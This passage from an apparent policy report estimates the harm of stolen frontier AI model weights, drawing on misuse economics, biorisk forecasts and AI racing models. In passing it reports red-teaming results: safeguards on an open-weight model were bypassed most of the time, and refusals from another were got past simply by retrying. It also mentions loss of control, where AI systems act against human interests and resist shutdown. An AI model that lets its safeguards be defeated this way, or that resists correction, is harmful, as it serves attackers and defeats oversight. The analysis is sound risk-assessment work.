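The analyst should not subtract those months from the open-weight lag. Moonshot and Z.ai made the models that lead the recent comparisons, so anything they gained from distillation has already shortened the measured lag. If American developers stopped distillation, the lag would probably grow, and so would the harm from a theft of weights.

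Spies could also steal the techniques and design know-how that a developer uses to improve its AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls these "algorithmic insights". Some are short enough to leak in a conversation. An insight can improve several generations of models, but only for a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights provide a working model at once. A gang would therefore prefer the weights, while a well-equipped state laboratory might prefer the insights.

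According to an estimate in the RAND report, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods were eight months out of date would need twice its rival's computing to train an equal model, and stealing the methods would remove the difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to quantify the harm from a theft, so the analyst has to judge how many months a particular theft would save.

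If a state already steals insights, it will build an equal model sooner without the weights, so stealing them gives it a shorter head start. A state might also start stealing insights because a new security measure has put the weights out of reach. The analyst has to include that substitution in the future without the theft, or they will credit the measure with preventing harm that still happens by another route. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. A laboratory that studied a stolen model could still be using those methods after the model was obsolete.

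Stealing the weights adds almost nothing for most uses of a frontier model, because those uses are open to anyone who can get an account. The weights are worth more to someone who wants a use that the developer blocks, freedom from monitoring, or a model that is not on general sale. How much more depends on how well the safeguards work. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, published through Anthropic, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never bypassed those on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but if it is roughly right, a paid Claude account is a poor substitute for the weights when the aim is hacking, and an open-weight model is a much closer one.

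### Do running costs protect the weights?

A thief who avoids the cost of training still has to pay to run the model. Developers had long improved their models mainly by putting more computing into training, which they do once and a thief gets for free. Ord argued in 2025 that weights could become less worth stealing because developers had recently begun to put more computing into each answer as well, and a thief would have to supply that computing.

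Ord considered a case in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the computing used to run models grows a hundredfold. The stolen weights would save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-scale model, and that cost had been falling about fourfold a year. A thief who wanted to use the model as widely as people use the leading ones would spend far more running it than the theft had saved. A given set of chips would also handle only 1% as many tasks as if the improvement had come from training.

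Training has since grown beyond that scale. According to the data behind Edwards and Emberson's index, training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, OpenAI's GPT-5 took about three times as many, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 24 times as many, although Epoch labels the two later figures speculative. RAND's report says training compute for frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. A thief in 2026 therefore avoids a much larger training bill than in Ord's case.

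Running costs are also modest for small-scale crime. AISI's simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand runs at $85 each would cost $85,000, which a successful ransomware gang could afford.

The gang would need enough hardware to load the model. Developers rarely disclose the size of closed models, but Tunguz (2026) puts the open-weight Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of 20 chips with 140 gigabytes each. An organized group could rent that many. A lone attacker with a gaming computer could not run a model that large, but could soon run a comparable one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match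 frontier performance within a year or less.

Ord's argument is stronger for a state that wants to use the model throughout its economy, or to run thousands of copies on AI research. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That 10% is far more than a hacking campaign needs, but with the same model China could do about a seventh as much work as the United States, and any chips it used for the stolen model would be unavailable for training its own.

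In the formula, a shortage of chips lowers the extra harm per year but does not change the head start. This reduction applies only to harms that grow with the number of copies running, such as mass fraud or automated research. If a thief needs the model to succeed just once, for instance at finding a flaw in a power grid's software, the analyst should reduce the extra harm little or not at all.

### What makes the head start longer

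Researchers usually date a closed model from its public release, but a thief could copy it earlier. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, a thief who copies it on the day it is finished gains three months that a lag measured from release dates leaves out. Both Raschka and Edwards and Emberson caution that companies may hold stronger models than the ones they have released. Restricted models such as Mythos Preview add to the problem, since ordinary customers may never get access to them.

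Removing safeguards lengthens a thief's head start over a paying customer, who has to wait for a model that permits the same uses. It adds little to the head start over someone with a recent open-weight model. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of such models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

This could change if open-weight developers found safeguards that survive tampering, or if they stopped publishing their best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An effective worldwide ban would have kept capable open models from criminals, but any stolen model would then have stayed useful to them for longer. The value of protecting closed weights therefore depends partly on government policy on open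 weights.

Thieves can also pass copies on. A state laboratory that was three months from an equal model might leak the weights to a gang that would have waited nine. Each holder then needs its own calculation, and the analyst adds the results:

H = the sum, over all holders, of (extra harm per year × that holder's head start)

A holder's head start begins when it receives the copy. If the gang got the file two months after the theft, it would have seven months left. If the thief posted the weights online, every capable attacker would become a holder on the same day, and neither the developer nor the thief could recall the copies. The extra harm per year could then be many times larger, even though no single attacker's head start had grown.

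### The example with a nine-month head start

In the invented example, the head start is nine months for everyone who gets a copy. A real analysis would use a separate figure for each thief. Nine months is longer than most current measures of the open-weight lag, but it would suit a model stolen a few months before its release.

Nine months is 0.75 years, so every $1 billion of extra harm per year adds $750 million to H. With a disproportion factor of 1, the measure breaks even when H is $10 billion. The extra harm would have to be about $13.3 billion a year ($10 billion ÷ 0.75) to reach that level.

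| Head start | H for each $1 billion of extra harm per year | Break-even extra harm per year, factor of 1 | Break-even extra harm per year, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.25 billion | $40 billion | $4 billion |
| 9 months | $0.75 billion | $13.3 billion | $1.33 billion |
| 2 years | $2 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |

H is eight times as large for a two-year head start as for a three-month one. If the factor is 1 and the extra harm is $10 billion a year, the developer could reject the measure if the head start were nine months but would have to adopt it if it were two years.

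A three-month head start is close to Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in early December 2026. It would be a fair assumption for a model already on sale if open-weight developers kept up that pace and the public benchmarks were accurate. A two-year head start would require a larger change, such as developers no longer publishing strong open-weight models. Even two years might be too short for a laboratory that could build on the stolen copy.

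Constant extra harm is less plausible over a longer head start. If the harm instead fell in a straight line to zero by the end of the head start, H would be half as large in every row and the break-even figures would double, to about $26.7 billion a year for a nine-month head start at a factor of 1.

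## Pricing misuse by criminals and terrorists

Misuse is the easiest part of H to express in money, because deaths, injuries and property damage already have prices. The analyst still has to estimate how much more of each a theft would cause.

### From attempts to dollars

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the yearly harm from one kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success. For a theft, this becomes:

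extra harm per year = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with the theft) − (the same product, without the theft)

Suppose a gang attacks 100 companies a year, succeeds 5% of the time and does $1 million of damage to each victim. If a stolen model raised its success rate to 8%, the gang would have three more victims and do $3 million more harm a year, or $2.25 million over a nine-month head start. If the model also let the gang attack 150 companies a year, it would have 12 victims instead of 5, and the extra harm would be $7 million a year.

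Testing a model provides much more evidence about the success rate than about the number of attempts, which depends on how many people want to do harm and what else they could do with their time.

### Baselines for cybercrime

Criminals attack companies constantly, so an analyst can use past losses as a starting point for pricing cyber misuse. *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025), published by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), puts the cost of significant cyberattacks to British businesses at £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. An attack counts as significant if it succeeds and costs at least £500, and the average significant attack costs almost £195,000. If a theft of model weights raised these losses by 10% for nine months, the extra harm in Britain would be about £1.1 billion (£14.7 billion × 0.10 × 0.75).

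The £14.7 billion probably leaves out much of the damage from the largest attacks. The study behind it, KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), multiplied an average cost, drawn mainly from American incidents, by the estimated number of British firms that suffer such an attack. The average was a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few huge losses, so it represents a typical attack fairly but underestimates the total. If one attack costs £10,000 and another £1 million, their geometric mean is £100,000, and multiplying it by two gives £200,000 instead of the true £1.01 million. KPMG called its results "indicative only".

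A single attack can be large even by national standards. According to RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the company an estimated £1.9 billion, or 13% of KPMG's figure for a whole year. *Cybercrime* (Rigby, 2026), a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question, cites an official estimate that an attack on critical national infrastructure could temporarily raise government borrowing by around £30 billion. That sum indicates the scale, but an analyst should not count it as harm, because borrowing measures the effect on public finances.

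*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates worldwide cybercrime losses at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* breaks this down into roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in additional spending on defense. A 1% rise in the total lasting nine months would cost $3.75 billion on the central estimate, with a range of $750 million to $7.5 billion across the interval.

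### How much AI adds to an attack

Estimating harm from a baseline requires an estimate of the percentage increase. The most detailed public attempt to provide one is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the nonprofit SaferAI. It models nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to sabotage of power companies by states. It follows a six-step procedure that some of the same researchers set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

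For each kind of attack, the team estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. An attacker has to complete several steps, such as breaking in, gaining administrator rights and moving between machines, so the team estimated the chance of completing each step, given success in the one before, and multiplied the results. The team first made these estimates for attackers with little or no AI, using threat reports and past cases, then asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

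Nine cybersecurity experts answered that question for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Human experts were too scarce and slow to cover the other scenarios, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. A computer simulation then drew values from the ranges given by the human and simulated experts to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

The scenario that the human experts assessed concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized businesses. Without AI, the arithmetic is:

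10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The simulated experts' most likely total was $103 million (range $9 million to $1.7 billion) with the best AI systems of October 2025, and $196 million (range $30 million to $2.9 billion) with an AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. These distributions have long upper tails, so their averages are higher than their most likely values. Average losses rose with the October 2025 systems in seven of the nine scenarios. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

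Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the nearly 200-fold range supports that advice. The structure of their model is more useful because it assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, as a holder of stolen weights would. They did not model the new defenses that companies might adopt in response, so the estimates may be too high.

An analyst can also use the baseline to estimate how much damage one gang could do. Each gang in the example does about $10.2 million of damage a year. If a stolen model doubled a gang's success rate, the gang would do another $10.2 million a year, or $7.7 million over nine months. Murray and colleagues assume that about 200 gangs of this size exist. If all of them had the model, the extra damage over those nine months would be about $1.5 billion. About a fifth of that would be ransom, which is a transfer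 from the victims to the gangs.

Ordinary ransomware would therefore not justify the $200 million measure at a factor of 1, since the measure breaks even only at $10 billion of harm per theft. Cybercrime would cause that much harm only if the model spread to many kinds of criminals or made a much larger attack possible.

### The hacking ability of Mythos-class models

The SaferAI estimates predate a large jump in AI models' hacking ability. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on the same 32-step simulated network attack it used to measure the open-weight lag. Anterola and colleagues report that the model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, completed it in 2 of 10. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, failed all 10 attempts, and no model from before 2026 had completed the attack. Mythos Preview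 also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. With six successes, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%. The rate also depends on spending, because models got further when the testers let them process more text, and their progress showed no sign of leveling off at the limit of 100 million tokens. The test used a simulated network instead of a real company's, and Anterola and colleagues treat the result as the best public proxy for criminal success, not a direct estimate. They also cite an outside analysis in which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at writing attacks but had a less clear advantage at discovering flaws on a fixed budget.

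From this evidence and their own assumptions, Anterola and colleagues calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to global cybercrime losses. About $49.7 billion would come from phishing, email fraud and common malware, and $18.3 billion from more skilled attackers. They subtracted nothing for defenders' use of AI. If better defenses prevented three-quarters of the extra phishing, fraud and common malware, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

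The $67.9 billion is not the harm from a theft. Anterola and colleagues compared a world in which anyone could use the model with one in which attackers had no AI. But criminals already have strong open-weight models, and a thief may keep the copy private. Two invented adjustments show how much this matters:

- Suppose open-weight models already give criminals 90% of the gain, and the thief posts the weights online. The leak then adds $6.8 billion a year, or about $5.1 billion over nine months.
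- Suppose instead that the thief keeps the copy and accounts for 1% of the criminal use that a public leak would allow. The theft then adds about $51 million over nine months.

The hundredfold difference comes entirely from what the thief does with the file, which no benchmark measures. The assumption that open-weight models already give criminals 90% of the gain is just as important. If they gave only half, the leak would do five times as much harm.

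Past losses are least useful for pricing the worst cases. In a July 2026 report listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, Matthew van der Merwe estimated that a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid.

### Forecasts of biological attacks

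Biological attacks have been so rare that analysts depend on forecasts. The largest survey of experts on how language models might change the risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities.

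The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025.

The survey also asked how safeguards would affect the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two sets of safeguards were also in place. The first would require AI companies to keep the weights of frontier models closed and defend the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. The second would require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

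The survey did not ask about theft, but the experts evidently thought that controlling access to both models and DNA could prevent most of the added risk. A thief with the weights would avoid the controls on model access but would still have to get an order past a DNA supplier, so a theft would undo only part of the 0.85-point reduction. The survey does not show how large that part is, because the 0.4% forecast applies to both kinds of safeguard together.

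An analyst can still use the reduction to get a rough ceiling for a public leak. If the leak undid all of it for nine months, the chance of an epidemic would rise by about 0.64 percentage points. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, that is about 640 more expected deaths. At $13 million per death, the harm would be about $8.3 billion. The true figure should be lower because DNA screening would still work, although a deadlier epidemic would raise it.

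It should also be lower because the safeguards in the survey do not match conditions in late 2026, when developers publish capable open-weight models. If those models trail frontier models by ten months or less on biology, as they seem to on general tests, they matched o3 by early 2026. Stealing a newer model would then add only the capabilities that open-weight models lack.

### From a capability to a death toll

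In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the harm in money for one kind of attacker, an individual or very small group that tries to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He estimated how many people have the relevant education, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, and how many would try in a given year. He then estimated the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic (about 20%) and how many people it would kill (100,000 to 10 million).

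Righetti applied this to an AI system that enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan the attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. That means 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he valued at about $100 billion. At $13 million per death, the total would be $156 billion.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave a somewhat smaller median increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%. The ranges are very wide, with Righetti's own 90% range for yearly deaths with such an AI system running from 1,200 to 305,000. His results resemble those of the institute's survey, but he co-wrote the survey, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

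These figures describe an ability available to millions of people. They could apply to stolen weights posted online, if no open-weight model was already as capable, but not to a copy that stayed inside a foreign intelligence agency, where no lone attacker could use it.

The difficulty of the physical work may also limit the increase. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and note that language models mostly help where the obstacle is information. Suppose a model raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 80%, while the chance of completing everything else remains 1%. The overall chance of success quadruples from 0.2% to 0.8%, but more than 99% of attempts still fail. Anterola and colleagues did not estimate expected casualties because they judged the evidence too thin to support a number. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk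 evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes the related criticism that existing tests arguably fail to measure important physical bottlenecks.

### What a pandemic costs

Multiplying a death toll by the value of a statistical life leaves out much of what a pandemic costs. The economists Cutler and Summers, in *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"*, estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Lost output over the following decade made up $7.6 trillion, and early deaths, lasting damage to survivors' health, and anxiety and depression made up the other $8.4 trillion or so. According to NBER's *The Economic Cost of COVID-19*, Cutler and Summers priced the deaths with the values that federal agencies use. The Los Angeles Times reported in *COVID-19 will cost U.S. $16 trillion, almost a full year's GDP* (2020) that the total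 was four times the output lost in the Great Recession.

An analyst should use these figures with care, because the output loss comes from official projections made in July 2020, before any vaccine was available, and covers only one country. The loss also depends on how governments and the public respond, which might differ for a deliberate attack. But the estimate suggests that lost output can be about as large as all the harm to health, so an analysis that counts only deaths may miss around half of the cost.

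### The running example: 75 expected deaths

In the invented example, the theft raises the yearly chance of an event that kills one million people by 1 in 10,000, and it does so for the nine months of the head start. The conversion is:

1/10,000 per year × 0.75 years × 1,000,000 deaths = 75 expected deaths

75 × $13 million = $975 million, or about $0.98 billion

The result would be 1 in 10,000 if the theft added one serious attempt every 100 years, 1 attempt in 20 produced a working pathogen, and 1 release in 5 became an epidemic. The last figure matches Righetti's estimate, and the other two are made up. The result would also be 1 in 10,000 if there were already two attempts every 100 years and the theft added none, but raised the share that ended in such an epidemic by half a percentage point.

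The assumed increase of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, is about one eighty-fifth of the reduction that the institute's experts expected from safeguards. An increase that small might be reasonable if the thief keeps the weights fairly private. Spread over the world's population, the 75 deaths amount to a risk of about 1 in 110 million per person, which is small enough for the value of a statistical life to apply. Using the American value for everyone assigns a death in any country the same monetary value as a death in the United States.

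The result changes in proportion to the assumed probability:

| Increase in the yearly chance | Expected deaths over nine months | Harm given theft | Yearly benefit of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.5 | $98 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75 | $975 million | $19.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 750 | $9.75 billion | $195 million |

The last column multiplies the harm by 0.02, the measure's reduction in the yearly chance of theft. At 1 in 10,000, the benefit is about a tenth of the $200 million cost. Even at a disproportion factor of 10, the spending limit would be $195 million, slightly below the cost, so the measure would not be compulsory. At 1 in 1,000, the measure narrowly misses being required at a factor of 1 and is clearly required at a factor of 2.

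Counting lost output can also change the decision. If the event also cost $7.6 trillion in output, as Cutler and Summers estimated for COVID-19, the expected loss would grow by about $570 million and H would be about $1.5 billion. The limit at a factor of 10 would then be about $309 million, and the developer would have to adopt the measure. The running example counts only deaths, not lost output or cybercrime, and uses $0.98 billion for misuse.

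### Can anyone forecast an attack without precedent?

Skeptics object that a forecast of something that has never happened carries little information. Forecasters learn from being wrong, and nobody has been able to check forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics against a series of them. Forecasters also disagree widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 forecasters. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A factor of ten was enough to reverse the decision in the table above.

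Part of that survey's forecast could also be checked against an experiment, which is rare. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The second group was roughly in the position of someone with stolen weights. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they knew the work best.

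AI mastered the virology test years earlier than forecasters expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory far less than they had predicted.

Defenders of forecasting can reply that the trial shows how to improve the estimates. Researchers can't run an experiment on epidemics, but they can test individual steps and revise the forecast. The forecasts respond to evidence in the expected direction. After the 65 forecasters who took a second survey learned the trial's results, their median forecast for an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

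The reply is only partly convincing. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which can make forecasts agree without making them more accurate. Their outbreak forecast fell by only a third, even though they had overestimated the AI group's success by a factor of five. Much of the forecast must therefore depend on judgments the trial did not test, such as how many people would attempt an attack and whether the pathogen would spread.

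The forecasts seem good enough to show that 1 in 10,000 is a reasonable assumption, but not to distinguish it from 1 in 1,000. An analyst should do the calculation with both figures. The trial used models now more than a year old, so repeating it with a current model whose safeguards had been removed would probably narrow the range more than another survey would.

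## Pricing proliferation to rival states and a faster race

A state that steals a frontier model may do harm without ever attacking anyone with it. If the theft brings a rival closer to the leading developer, both may build faster and test less, and a resulting accident or war could cost far more than the crimes priced so far. The harm arises in four steps:

1. A state laboratory gets the weights and skips months of work.
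2. The leader's margin over that state shrinks.
3. One side or both change how fast they build and how much care they take.
4. The change makes a war, a serious accident or a loss of control more or less likely. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and nobody can correct them or shut them down.

H includes only the harm at the end of the chain, but the analyst needs every step to estimate the change in probability, and any step can fail. A state with few chips gains less from the weights, and even one with plenty may need years to turn a model into military strength. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, predicts that a regime will field some new capabilities "in weeks, not years". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disagrees in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He found that electricity took decades to transform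 armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, though he allows that AI could spread faster if it speeds up its own development. If he is right, a nine-month head start would give a thief little military advantage.

The leader might also never discover the theft. It would then have no reason to react, and at first only the thief's behavior would change.

### How a smaller lead can reduce care

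The standard argument that a narrow lead is dangerous comes from a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

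A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). The second team gives up the chase when letting the leader win pays at least as well, which is true as long as s is no higher than Δ ÷ e. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without tempting the second team to compete:

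leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If a theft halves the gap to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. With enmity at 0.5, the same theft raises it from zero to 40%. These percentages come from the model's artificial scale and are not forecasts, but they illustrate how a theft raises the risk by narrowing the gap that gives the leader room to take precautions.

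The result depends on the strong assumptions that the first powerful AI settles the contest, that cutting precautions always makes a team faster, and that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. It also assumes that the teams are equally hostile to one another and cannot negotiate or make threats. The result should not be taken literally, since it implies that if a theft made two teams exactly equal, the leader would take no precautions and disaster would be certain.

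Under other assumptions, a theft matters less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure if its rival keeps going. By that formula, an extra unit of capability adds the same amount to the leader's security whether the leader is one month ahead or twelve. A theft would therefore make the leader less secure without giving it a new reason to hurry. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the smallest lead guarantees victory if the technology is fully predictable. As uncertainty grows, a lead matters less, and so does a theft that removes it.

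*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a catastrophe, however large, would not frighten both sides into caution and so would not limit the harm from a narrower gap. A shared disaster reduces every racer's payoff by the same amount, so its size cancels out when each one decides whether to wait or deploy.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by letting two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm passes the threshold. Two firms that are level with it earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing if:

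yearly hazard from racing > (1 − g) × (profit growth when both race)

If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, slowing down becomes more profitable than racing once racing carries a 10% yearly risk of disaster. A higher risk restrains these firms because slowing down reduces the danger to their own profits. But 10% a year is an enormous risk for the public to bear before self-interest leads firms to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that firms would slow down more readily if they also cared about harm to society.

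### Four ways to price a lost lead

The thief's savings on research and training are the easiest amount to calculate. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, but that money supports two whole industries, and one theft would save only a small part of it. The thief would also save less than the victim spent. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, so a Chinese laboratory would not have paid for all the research itself. The larger flaw is that savings measure the thief's gain, not the harm to others. If a state saved $2 billion, the estimate would be the same whether it spent the money on hospitals or missiles.

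An analyst could instead estimate what the leader would have to spend to restore its margin. No published figure exists, but growth rates from the RAND report on algorithmic insights allow a rough calculation. Over nine months, training compute grows 3.3-fold, and better algorithms have the same effect as a further 2.2-fold increase. A leader making up nine months with computing power alone would therefore need about seven times as much for its next model. If the planned training run cost $1 billion, the extra computing power would cost about $6 billion.

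That sum assumes the leader can buy seven times as many chips at the same price and put them to work at once. It would also be a poor measure of the lead's value, because eroding a lead can cost much less than building one. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The worst flaw is that the spending would itself accelerate the race, so an analyst who priced the lost lead this way would be treating as a remedy something that may be part of the harm.

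Past payments to keep a lead provide a third price. American chipmakers lose revenue because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that Anthropic had also stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. Neither Chhabra nor Anthropic's paper gives an amount for these lost sales. According to the House committee, American taxpayers paid billions of dollars to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from telephone networks, but that money went toward undoing a dependence on a rival's technology rather than staying ahead of it.

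The analyst converts such a payment into a price per month by dividing it by the months of lead it bought. If a government gave up $10 billion of chip sales and gained six months, it paid about $1.7 billion per month. At that rate, a theft that shortened the lead by nine months would do $15 billion of harm. The number of months gained is the weak point in this calculation. Anthropic credits export controls with much of America's lead, while Ding warns that they could speed up China's development of its own high-end chips. If the controls shortened the lead, the government gave up the sales and lost months as well.

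Non-proliferation budgets have a clearer purpose, which is to slow the spread of weapons. But they cover many countries and materials, and a government may set them by habit or political bargaining. They reflect what a legislature was willing to pay, which can differ greatly from the harm the spending prevented.

The remaining method multiplies the change in the chance of a catastrophe by the number of lives at stake and the VSL. It is the only one of the four that measures the harm itself, so an analyst should use it for H. Its weakness is that nobody can observe the probability. The other three prices can be used to check whether the answer is plausible, but they should not be added to it, because they are alternative measures of the same loss.

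### Jones's model of spending on catastrophic risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the best-known attempt to apply ordinary values of life to an AI catastrophe, and the source of the $100,000-per-person figure used earlier. Its argument starts from COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

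In the model, a typical person divides an income between consumption and spending on safety. At the end of a period, normally ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. Spending lowers the chance of extinction, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and part of the risk remains however much people spend. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

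share of income spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. For an American, it is about 180 years, which is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of income.

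Jones regarded those inputs as lower bounds. His baseline keeps the 1% risk but assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when one assumption changes.

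| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, $10 million value of life | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be eliminated | 5.9% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

By Jones's approximation, optimal spending falls to zero when the risk is roughly 0.3% and the other baseline values are unchanged. He also ran 10 million simulations that drew the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varied the other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to about 13%.

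Those results give a regulator very little guidance on the right total, because it depends almost entirely on the assumed risk, and experts disagree about that risk by more than Jones's range. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The results do support a narrower claim, which Shulman and Thornley also defend in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that governments can justify much more spending on catastrophic risks through standard cost-benefit analysis, without appealing to the interests of distant generations.

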